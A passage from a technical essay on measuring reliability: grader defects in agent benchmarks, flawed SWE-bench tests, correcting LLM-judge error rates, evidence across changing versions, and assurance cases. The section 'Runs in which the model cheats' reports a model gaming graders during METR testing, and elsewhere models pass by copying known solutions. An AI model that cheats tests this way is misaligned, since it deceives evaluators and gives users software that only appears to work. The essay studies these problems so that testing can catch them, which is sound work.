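- If the grader crashes partway through, it restores the state and reports the error.
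- After the session ends, the database still holds what the agent left, with no extra actions on record.

The other three rely on episodes with known answers. An agent that does nothing, or only says the right words, must fail. The reference solution must pass, and so must an acceptable alternative spelling of a required answer.

To test the eight checks, Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the grader. Some versions did not restore the database, restored it only when nothing went wrong, or did not restore the list of actions. Others gave verdicts that depended on the order of grading, passed everything, ignored the database, or demanded exact wording. Chen tried 21 defective versions on the shop tasks, the airline tasks and a small artificial example, which made 63 combinations. A separate test could distinguish the defective grader from the working one in 57 of these, and the checks caught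 54 of the 57. The checks raised no false alarms on the repaired grader.

The three misses were the same defect, which went undetected in each setting. The defective grader hides its own crashes, so the check for crashes has nothing to examine and records "not applicable". Chen warns that 54 out of 57 is not a detection rate for unknown defects, because the same person wrote the defects and the checks. The method also failed to transfer to a second benchmark, because an outside harness can't reconstruct the correct final state in that benchmark's software. Still, grading a finished episode twice takes almost no extra work, and it would have revealed the tau-bench defect.

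Researchers seldom test whether graders catch planted faults. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models wrote test oracles or acted as them. Most of the evaluations instead measured how closely an oracle resembled a known one.

Tests with planted failures also don't measure how often a grader raises false alarms. *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning* (Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) describes six programs that check whether a model's statements about materials obey physical laws. The programs caught every planted error, but people who reviewed real cases the programs had flagged confirmed only 77% to 95% of them, depending on the program. The program with the lowest confirmation rate checks X-ray measurements to within half a degree, and most of its false alarms were claims that had missed a real peak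 by less than one degree.

### The language of the test materials

A correct grader can still give different results when other parts of the test change. Agents in tau-bench read a policy document, descriptions of their tools, and error messages. Chen translated these into Chinese, separately and together, for one agent that sometimes *collapsed*. An agent collapsed if it gave at least five nearly empty replies in a row without using a tool.

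| Materials in Chinese | Episodes that collapsed | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | (baseline) |
| Error messages | 4.5% | +5.2 points |
| Policy | 2.6% | +5.1 points |
| Tool descriptions | 0.6% | +9.6 points |
| All three | 1.8% | +5.6 points |

When the simulated customer wrote in Chinese instead of English, collapses rose from 6.5% to 13.2% in the shop tasks but fell from 9.7% to 4.3% in the airline tasks. Neither change had a clear effect on overall success.

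Chen ran the English baseline at least a day before the single translations, and the provider could have changed the model in between, so the ranking of the three documents is uncertain. The reversal between shop and airline is better evidence that a supplier who tests an agent in English can't assume the failure rate will stay the same, or even that it will change in a particular direction, after translating part of the system.

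### Correct solutions rejected

SWE-bench's tests come from the software projects that supply its problems. Engineers wrote each test to check one particular fix, so a test can reject a different fix that also works. Human experts screened the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for such flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138.

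They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. For example, one description covers a single fix to a mathematical function, but the tests check three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

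The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. When the best published score was 80.9%, faulty tests could have caused most of the remaining failures.

Some models pass the flawed tests anyway, which is a sign of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning referred to a later release of the software that contained the detail the tests required.

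OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Most of the faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, but some tests were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. The agents found weak tests in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers in 9.4%.

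The best model passes 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% are broken, the model must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark, through weak tests, good guesses or prior knowledge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

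### Wrong solutions accepted

An audit of problems that models fail is unlikely to find wrong solutions that the tests accept. Other researchers have checked solutions that passed. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also ran the projects' other tests, and 7.8% of the passing solutions from three AI tools failed them. The tools' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average.

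*UTBoost* (2025) added generated tests and corrected the program that reads the test results. It found 169 wrong solutions recorded as passes in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in a smaller set called Lite. About a quarter of the places on the Verified leaderboard changed, and the top two systems, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

The largest estimate comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They generated plausible but wrong solutions and wrote tests to reject them. These tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

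Estimates of the error rate tend to rise with the effort put into finding errors, so the smaller ones are probably too low. The largest could be too high, since new tests can be too strict in the same way as the old ones. An audit therefore needs to check both for tests that are too strict and for tests that are too weak. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an AI agent must show that a test is too strict by writing a reasonable solution that the test rejects, or too weak by producing an input on which an accepted solution goes wrong. A language model still decides whether the rejected solution was reasonable.

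Even a thorough audit can't recover information that the grader never collects. In *RoboBugBench*, Tuzikov (2026) tested a grader that installs a repair in a robot's navigation software and drives the robot through a simulation. He wrote 11 fake repairs that hide a fault without fixing it, and the grader accepted all of them. Statistically comparing the robot's movements with those after a correct repair would have rejected four of the fakes and none of five genuine repairs. Changing the threshold to reject seven fakes would also have rejected one genuine repair. Some of the remaining fakes leave no trace in the recorded behaviour, so catching them requires recording more of what happens inside the software.

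### Runs in which the model cheats

A model can also exploit a grader's weaknesses. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was measuring the model's *50% time horizon*, the human working time needed for tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication.

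| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is natural for a reliability claim, because a user who needs working software gains nothing from a run that passes the tests only by cheating. But this scoring may understate what the model could do if it didn't cheat.

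Dropping the runs with cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks, according to R&D World, so the remaining runs provide little evidence of where the model's limit lies. Counting cheating as success leaves the grader's missed failures uncorrected. All three figures also depend on METR detecting the cheating, since any it overlooked counts as a success in every row. METR considers none of them a robust measurement.

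### Correcting a judging model's count

When the grader is another language model, its mistakes may be frequent but measurable. *Veritas* (2026) tested the judging model used by the MCP-Atlas benchmark. On 72 of 500 tasks, the model's verdict changed when it graded the same answer again, and on 47 it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently.

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the failure rate it reports. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of correct answers it passes. The answers it flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

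observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of correct answers. If it flags 3% of a model's answers, the true failure rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge would flag about 103 real failures and 197 correct answers. If it flags only 2%, the corrected rate is zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags. If it flags 1%, the formula gives an impossible negative rate.

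### Why rare failures are a problem

The correction subtracts the judge's false-alarm rate from the observed failure rate. Both are small, so a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the result. If the false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 2%, the observed 3% would mean a true failure rate of 2.5%. If it were 3%, the true rate would be zero.

Testers have to estimate both error rates from a *calibration set*, a sample of answers that people have also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

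[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)².

Here p is the observed rate in n answers, θ is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity and b is the specificity. The calibration set has m₀ correct answers and m₁ failures.

With 10,000 judged answers and a calibration set of 500 correct answers and 100 failures, the corrected rate is still 1.3%, but its 95% interval runs from zero to about 2.8%. The middle term, for false alarms, accounts for 92% of the variance within the brackets. Judging a million more answers would hardly narrow the interval, because only more human grading can improve the estimate of the false-alarm rate.

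Using the same human effort to grade the model's answers directly may be better. This table compares three ways of using 600 human grades in the example.

| Method | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Judge's count with the correction | 0.82 points |
| People grade 600 random answers, no judge | 0.46 points |
| Both combined | 0.40 points |

The last row uses PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in the human grades and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's failure rates on the two sets of answers. It gives the judge less weight when its verdicts agree poorly with people's. Here the judge's 10,000 verdicts are worth about as much as 200 extra human grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several such methods.

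Outside knowledge of the judge's error rates can also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses limits on those rates in its estimate. If testers had good reason to put the false-alarm rate between 1.5% and 2.5%, the failure rate in the example would be between about 0.6% and 1.9%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the calibration data to formally test whether a model's failure rate is below a required limit.

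### When the judge's error rates change

All these calculations need the right error rates, which can differ from one model to the next. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a judge graded two models' answers to biology questions. The correction divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. At zero, the judge's verdicts would carry no information. The division magnifies any mistake in the calibration, about elevenfold at 0.09. In one such comparison, using a single calibration for both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence.

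Stronger models may be harder to judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used AI models to judge solutions to 250 SWE-bench problems from 35 systems. The judges accepted failed solutions from the better half of the systems 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed solutions from the weaker half. If a judge caught 80% of an older model's failures but only 57% of a newer model's, a correction based on the older model would understate the newer model's failure rate by about 30%.

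But SWE-bench's own tests determined which solutions counted as failures. Since those tests reject some correct solutions, the judges may sometimes have been right when they disagreed with the tests. Strong systems probably produce more correct solutions that the tests reject, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, testers need new human grades for each model before they rely on the correction.

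### Checking verdicts by hand

People can remove a judge's false alarms by rechecking every answer it flags. In the example, they would recheck 300 answers and confirm about 103 failures. Missed failures are harder to find because they are scattered among the 9,700 answers the judge passed.

Suppose people grade 300 random passes and find no missed failures. By the usual formula, ln(20)/300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passes are wrong. That still allows up to 97 missed failures, nearly as many as the judge caught, so the failure rate among the 10,000 answers could be between 1% and 2%.

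An audit is also quite likely to find no errors when the judge is poor. This judge misses a fifth of all failures, but only about 26 of its 9,700 passes are wrong, so an audit of 300 passes has a 45% chance of finding none of them.

To show that fewer than one pass in 1,000 is wrong, people would have to check about 3,000 passes without finding a mistake. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours. They would need to grade the same number of answers to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 without any judge, so the judge saves no human work for a claim that strict unless there is other evidence that it rarely misses failures.

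Audits need far fewer checks when the grader is often wrong. About 31% of the successes in Chen's original records were false, so checking ten of them at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one false success. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Three experts had reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found the flaws in 82 of them.

Testers can estimate the rate of very rare failures by sampling in a way that makes them more common and then reweighting the results, as researchers do for simulated crashes. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used 1,024 labelled answers per estimate, and its estimates were mostly close to the true rate, even when that was only a few failures in 100,000. At that rate, 1,024 ordinary answers would usually contain no failures. The estimates were far too low, or occasionally far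 too high, when the altered sampling produced few of the kinds of failure that occur in normal use.

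## What is left of the evidence when the system changes during testing?

A bound on the pfd applies only to the configuration that passed the tests, and few long campaigns keep one configuration throughout. Engineers fix faults, retrain neural networks and fit new sensors while they wait for results. The supplier of an AI product may edit the *prompt* (the standing instructions its model receives) or add a tool. A company that hosts a model for others can change it without telling them. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) points out that automated vehicles need very long tests and change often, so a full campaign for every version seems unaffordable.

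### Ten releases and 4,600 passes

Suppose the supplier of the pharmacy program issues ten releases during a campaign, and testers run 460 random prescriptions through each. All 4,600 pass. The usual formula gives a bound of 0.001 at 99% confidence, but only 460 of the passes belong to the release that pharmacies will use. Those support a bound of ln(100)/460, or 0.01.

The pooled figure limits the average pfd of the ten releases to 0.001. But if the first nine were perfect and the tenth had a pfd of 0.01, the average would be 0.001 and the campaign would still have a 1% chance of passing. The class-based bound also gives 0.01 for the tenth release when each release counts as a class. The tenth release had 10% of the tests but will have all of the real use, so the scale factor S is 10.

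Pooling is valid if no release is worse than the one before it. The earlier releases then fail at least as often as the latest, so if the latest has a pfd of 0.001, the chance of a clean campaign is at most 1%. Passing the tests doesn't establish that no release was worse. Testers who are 99% sure that each of the nine updates was harmless can be only about 91% sure that all nine were, if their doubts are independent.

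IEC 61508 avoids the problem by requiring that the evidence come from an identical version of the system. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, write that one might reasonably call this "too Draconian". Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old evidence is still relevant, though less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

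### A new version that is probably no worse

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the conservative Bayesian calculation for test miles to two versions of a car. Version A has driven a miles without a death, and version B has driven b miles. The assessor is θ sure that A's death rate is no higher than a very low target ε, and φ sure that B's rate is no higher than A's. If φ is greater than 1 − θ, the probability that B's rate is at most p is at least G/(G + H + J), where

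G = (φ + θ − 1)e^(−ε(a + b))

H = (1 − θ)e^(−p(a + b))

J = (1 − φ)e^(−pb).

In case G, both versions meet the target. In H, both have a rate just above p. In J, version A is almost perfect but B's rate is just above p. A's miles without a death make H less likely but not J, because an almost perfect car would have driven them without a death anyway, so only B's own miles can make J less likely.

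In the worked example, the target is a hundredth of the human death rate, and the assessor is 90% sure that version A meets it. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor is 95% sure that A is at least as safe as human drivers. The developer then releases version B. The last column comes from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, and the middle one follows from the formula.

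| Belief that B is no worse than A | Confidence in B before it has driven | Further miles without a death to regain 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | About 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | About 170 million |

With an 80% belief, B needs more miles than A did, because the assessor's 90% belief in the target applies directly only to A. An assessor who could justify the same 90% for B would do better to start again and ask for 69 million miles.

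The extra miles offer little protection if the belief in improvement is wrong. A version twice as deadly as human drivers has a 66% chance of driving 19 million miles without a death, and the assessor would then approve it with 95% confidence.

A very long failure-free record for version A can reduce confidence in B. In a similar example from Salako and colleagues, with φ at 95%, confidence in B peaks when A has driven 529 million miles without a failure, then slowly falls. Such a record is evidence that A is almost perfect, and the assessor's stated beliefs allow B to be worse than A in exactly that case.

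Confidence in B therefore depends on how the assessor words the belief. The assessor might be 95% sure that B is no worse than A, or 95% sure that A meets the requirement and B is no worse. The belief in the target might cover both versions or only A. With 75.5 million miles on A and none on B, Salako and colleagues' formulas give between about 90% and 95% confidence in B across these choices. They warn assessors not to pick whichever wording gives the best result.

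### Reasons to expect an improvement

The right wording depends on why the assessor expects B to be better. If a better team built B with better methods, B will usually be better, but it might be an unusually poor product of a good process. If B is A with an independent safety monitor added, it should fail only on some of the demands that make A fail, so it is no worse than A whatever A's pfd is.

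Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this stronger claim *unconditional improvement*. If it holds, a longer record for A always helps, and confidence in B rises towards φ, so an assessor who is 95% sure of the improvement can approach 95% confidence in B before any new tests. About 1,650 passes by B would then give 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.001, by their formula for the limit of a very long record, compared with about 4,600 from a flat prior.

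The remaining doubt is about mistakes in the design or its analysis, such as a monitor that interferes with the system it protects. Updating the main system raises a different problem from adding a monitor. Zhao and colleagues note that when a car's machine-learning software changes, the failures that its safety subsystem has to catch also change. An unchanged subsystem may then catch a smaller share of them.

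### Replacing a protection system

Nuclear operators face a similar question when they replace an old protection system with a new one built to the same requirements. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated the highest average probability of failure on demand (pfd) consistent with the assessor's beliefs. In their example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's pfd is below 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse.

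Before any tests, the worst-case average for the new system is 0.11, because the beliefs leave an 11% chance that it fails on every demand. Tests soon rule that out. The last column of the table adds a belief that the old system has a 50% chance of being perfect.

| Passes by the new system | Worst-case average pfd | With a 50% chance that the old system is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
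| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.000037 |

In the middle column, the average never falls below 0.001, no matter how many tests the new system passes, because the assessor hasn't ruled out that 0.001 is the best either system can do. This limit disappears if the assessor has good reason to believe the old system might be perfect.

If the belief in improvement is mistaken, the tests may not reveal the mistake. A replacement with a pfd of 0.002 has a 14% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it passed, the calculated average of 0.00104 would be about half the true value.

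Littlewood and colleagues show that it is optimistic to use the old system's range of plausible pfds as the prior for the new system, even when the new system is certain to be no worse. Assessors might think this cautious because it treats the new system as no better than the old one. In one case, the old system's average pfd is 0.001. After the new system passes 10,000 tests, this prior gives an average pfd of 0.000083, but the true worst case is 0.000138.

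An improvement can make a bad system just good enough to pass. Suppose the old system might have had a pfd of 0.01, which 10,000 tests would almost certainly expose. If the replacement lowers this to 0.0001, the system has a 37% chance of passing every test. Passing them all is then weaker evidence that the pfd is below 0.0001 than it would have been without the change.

### Predicting the next period of operation

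A developer may only need to know whether a fleet is likely to get through the next few months without an accident. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) start from a probability P that the vehicles have no dangerous design faults. They make no assumption about how often the vehicles would fail if they had such faults.

Let x be the chance that faulty vehicles would have survived all the operation so far. The chance that the fleet gets through k times as much future operation without a mishap is then

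[P + (1 − P)x^(k + 1)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

The conservative answer uses the value of x that makes the chance of no mishap smallest. If P is 90% and k is 5, that x is about 0.69, and the chance of no mishap is 94%. Only the ratio of future to past operation matters, so 1,000 clean miles give the same 94% for the next 5,000 miles as a million clean miles give for the next five million.

A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the fleet needs only about 17 months after its first year to complete five times as much operation as it did in that year. A second factory shortens the period further. The method lets a developer slow production to keep the risk within a chosen limit.

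If the belief in fault-free vehicles is wrong, the prediction can fail badly. If the vehicles average one mishap over the distance already driven, there is a 37% chance that they have had none so far, but a 99% chance that they will have at least one over the next five times that distance. Bishop and colleagues expect the method to suit simple vehicles in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine. They don't expect anyone to be highly confident that a car sold for use on all public roads has no dangerous faults.

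The calculation also assumes that the vehicles and their use stay the same. Suppose each software update has a 2% chance of adding a dangerous fault, independently of everything else. One update lowers the guaranteed chance of no mishap from 94% to 92%, and ten updates lower it to 77%.

### Robotaxi miles from many versions

These methods require each version's mileage, and operators disclose much less than that. NHTSA's crash report form has fields for the hardware and software versions, but companies can ask the agency to keep them confidential. Even a complete list of the versions involved in crashes wouldn't give a crash rate for each version without those mileages.

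Recall notices give a little more information. A 2025 notice covered 1,212 Waymo vehicles with fifth-generation systems running software released before November 2024. Vehicles with that software could hit gates and chains across a road. The notice identifies the affected software but doesn't give the miles driven with it.

Changing the system during testing matters more when the event being measured is rare. Suppose a fleet's 270 million miles came from 27 releases that drove ten million miles each. At Waymo's overall rate, one release would have about seven injury crashes, compared with about 38 for human drivers over the same distance, so a single release is enough to show a large difference. But ten million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 27 times the human rate. A claim about deaths therefore depends almost entirely on the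 miles driven by earlier releases, and so on the argument that the latest release is no worse than they were.

A developer might argue that a simple safety subsystem keeps the overall accident rate steady while the driving software changes. Zhao and colleagues allow this as a first approximation. They cite a study in which automated vehicles' accident rates appeared constant over time, but they don't think it justifies assuming a constant rate.

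Better logs would let assessors separate the evidence by software version and driving conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a car whose safety monitor repeatedly decides whether to intervene. In principle, a log can record the software version, sensor data and driving conditions for every decision. Analysts can then select, for example, only the decisions made by version 5.2 at 10 to 15 metres per second in dry urban daylight.

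Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that such full logging isn't always feasible. They found that leaving out the type of each failure can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic, even when assessors try to use the data cautiously. A record that mixes system versions has a similar gap, because nobody can recover the missing version labels from the totals.

### Hosted models that change without notice

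A tester of a hosted AI model sends requests to a model name, and the provider decides which servers and settings handle them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September of that year. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

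Anthropic's own evaluations had not shown the degradation that users reported. A tester who sent 300 separate requests during the first stage would have had a 91% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, though the answer might still have looked normal. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so 300 messages in one conversation would not have been independent tests of the service, and the tester's chance would have been only about 1%.

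Some providers offer no fixed versions, as Chen found with tau-bench in 2026. Any change by the provider, even an improvement, ends the old run of tests, and without a version record nobody can tell where that run ended.

### The harness is part of the item tested

An AI model relies on a harness, the software that passes it instructions, runs its tools and decides how much of its earlier work it can still see. Changing the harness can change the test result as much as changing the model. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working context.

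Each score is correct for the configuration that produced it. The foundation uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies. A business that plans to use Astra should ask which harness its product resembles, because the higher score may not carry over to a product that manages context differently.

METR's time-horizon estimates also changed while the models stayed the same. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which used a larger set of tasks and different software to run them, raised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes, 56% higher. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

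Anyone who compared an old estimate for one model with a new estimate for another would mistake part of this revision for progress. METR avoided that by re-estimating earlier models on the new basis. For the same reason, a supplier who changes the harness partway through a reliability test campaign should rerun some of the earlier tests with the new harness.

### Fixed versions and change-impact analysis

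The simplest safeguard is to freeze the configuration until testing ends. Testers can check that a file hasn't changed by recording its *hash*, a short code computed from the contents that will almost certainly differ if even one character changes. The record should cover the model or program, prompts, tool descriptions, settings, harness and grader.

Customers of a hosted model can't compute a hash of the model. They can use a dated version if the provider offers one, and record its name, the time of each request and the hashes of their own prompts and tools. But a fixed model can still run on wrongly configured servers, as the Anthropic faults showed.

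If a change is unavoidable, testers can use a *change-impact analysis* to work out which parts of the system it could affect. Suppose an update to the pharmacy program can alter only its answers for children, who make up 5% of real use. The testers can keep their old passes for adults and run 230 new tests on children's prescriptions. If all 230 pass, the class-based bound returns to 0.001, because 230 is 5% of 4,600.

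This saves 95% of the work, but only if the analysis is right. If there is a 1% chance that the update also affects adults, the doubt about the bound could rise from 1% to nearly 2%. Such analysis is hard to do for complex systems. Kokaly et al. (2017) report that engineers find it harder to trace a change's effects on requirements, specifications and test cases than on the code. They also cite inadequate impact analysis as one of the causes of past accidents.

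### Repeating control tests

Testers can look for unannounced changes with *control tests*, a fixed set that they repeat throughout the campaign. If the system normally passes them all and a change raises its failure rate on them to 1%, 300 tests have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure, since 1 − 0.99^300 is 0.951.

Control tests can easily miss smaller changes. If the failure rate rises fivefold, from 0.001 to 0.005, the system still has a 22% chance of passing all 300 control tests. To have a 95% chance of detecting a failure rate of 0.001, the testers would need 3,000 control tests, as many as a whole campaign needs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001.

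Control tests are also less sensitive when the system already fails some of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 2,300 separate tests before the change and 2,300 after it. Using the same items both times can reduce that number, because differences in difficulty between items then cancel out, but the items must stay private to avoid contamination.

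An ordinary program allows a much more sensitive check. It should give exactly the same output every time from the same starting state and input, so testers can compare whole outputs with stored copies. A difference shows that something has changed, even if both answers are correct. Most hosted models vary their wording between runs, so testers usually have to compare failure rates instead.

If a set of control tests reveals that the system has changed, the testers don't know exactly when it changed. Unless other records show when, they should set aside all ordinary results, passes and failures alike, since the last set of control tests that showed no change. Running 300 control tests after every 1,000 ordinary ones adds 30% to the work and leaves at most 1,000 ordinary results in doubt, provided the next set of control tests detects the change.

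## How do standards and assurance cases handle these doubts?

Engineers can set out the conditions behind a reliability claim in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each part. If the property is safety, they call the argument a safety case. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) trace the idea to Britain in the 1970s, when an official committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking. Companies have since written safety cases for oil rigs, railways, weapons, cars and some medical devices.

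An assurance case is structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter kind of assurance case, whose writers must search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason why the evidence may not support the claim, for example that the tests used an old drug database. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a hospital's report of wrong answers.

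### From a test report to a reliability claim

Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example based on the statistical testing of nuclear systems. In the first draft of the assurance case, an analyst uses a test report to directly support the claim that the pfd is below some figure, with a stated confidence. That step mixes a fact about the tests with an inference from it, so the analyst splits it in two. The report supports the claim that the system "passed N tests", and a statistical model is then used to derive a bound on the pfd from that result.

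The second step needs a *side claim*, a condition that must hold for the step to be valid. Here the side claim is that the statistical model is valid and that the analyst has applied it correctly. The match between the test profile and real use belongs under this side claim because it is an assumption of the model.

The analyst then asks whether an unreliable system could also have "passed N tests". Almost any system eventually will if failures along the way don't count, so the analyst changes the claim to "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

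Under this wording, a supplier cannot satisfy the new claim by restarting a test until the system passes. At Idaho, the second run satisfies its first half, but the second half is true only if the test equipment caused the missing trip in the first run. The assurance case would therefore have needed evidence for that explanation.

Next, a reviewer asks how anyone knows that the testers did their job properly. The analyst adds three claims:

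- The test oracle is sound.
- The test procedure is sound.
- The software tested is the actual software.

A further side claim is that nothing else threatens the result, and it needs its own evidence, much as a list of hazards does. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a full case to have several more claims besides these three. For example, the third claim covers the software but not the computer it runs on.

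Nobody can prove that a list of defeaters is complete. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar and Hunter (2025) observe that engineers have no standard way to search for defeaters, and sort real examples into seven broad categories that reviewers could use as prompts. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to argue that the main claim is false, which is easier than defending it because one strong defeater is enough.

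The example ends with an attempt to quantify the doubts using a Bayesian network like the one Littlewood and Wright built. This introduces new defeaters, because experts may supply invalid probabilities or give different ones when asked again. Bloomfield and Rushby aren't sure that these are the only problems, so they add a claim labelled "other doubts" with no evidence under it, which stays in the diagram as a reminder that the argument has a gap.

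### Why validating an oracle may count for nothing

Suppose the evidence for the oracle is that it performed well on the previous version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely that evidence would be if the oracle were sound, and how likely if it were not. One way to compare the two is the *Kemeny–Oppenheim measure*. For evidence e and claim c, it is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

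It is close to 1 for strong evidence, zero for evidence that is equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose last year's pharmacy program handled only adults, and the new version also handles children. In last year's checks, the reference table caught every planted error, but those errors all involved adults. The table was therefore equally likely to catch them all whether or not its entries for children were right. If that chance was 95% in both cases, the measure is zero, and the old checks provide no evidence about the entries for children.

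To learn something, the testers need a check that an unsound table would probably fail. If they plant wrong doses for children, a sound table might have a 95% chance of catching them all and an unsound one a 10% chance. The measure is then (0.95 − 0.10)/(0.95 + 0.10), or 0.81.

The zero applies only to what has changed. If the assessor also doubts the entries for adults, last year's checks are still useful, because a table with bad adult entries would probably have failed them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that knowing how the oracle is built and how separate the requirements are could restore some of the evidence's value. They don't usually recommend calculating the measure, and think a rough judgement of low, medium or high is enough to expose evidence that doesn't distinguish a good oracle from a bad one.

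### Adding up the doubts

Suppose the pharmacy program passes 4,600 tests, which leaves a 1% doubt that its pfd is below 0.001. The assessor has a further 5% doubt about the operational profile, 3% about the oracle and 2% about the configuration. In the worst case, any one of these problems would make the claim false and no two of them occur together. The total doubt is then the sum of the four, 11%.

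If the four doubts are independent, the total doubt is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 10.6%, only slightly less than their sum of 11%. If they overlap as much as possible, the total is 5%. It could be lower still, because the claim may be true even if the profile is wrong.

Another 4,600 passes would cut the statistical doubt from 1% to 0.01%, but the total doubt only from 11% to 10.01%. Halving the doubt about the profile instead would cut the total to 8.5%. To reach a total of 1%, the assessor could allow 0.25% for each of the four sources of doubt. About 6,000 passes would bring the statistical doubt down to 0.25%, but the assessor would also need to be 99.75% sure of each of the other three conditions.

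### What 11% doubt means for the next demand

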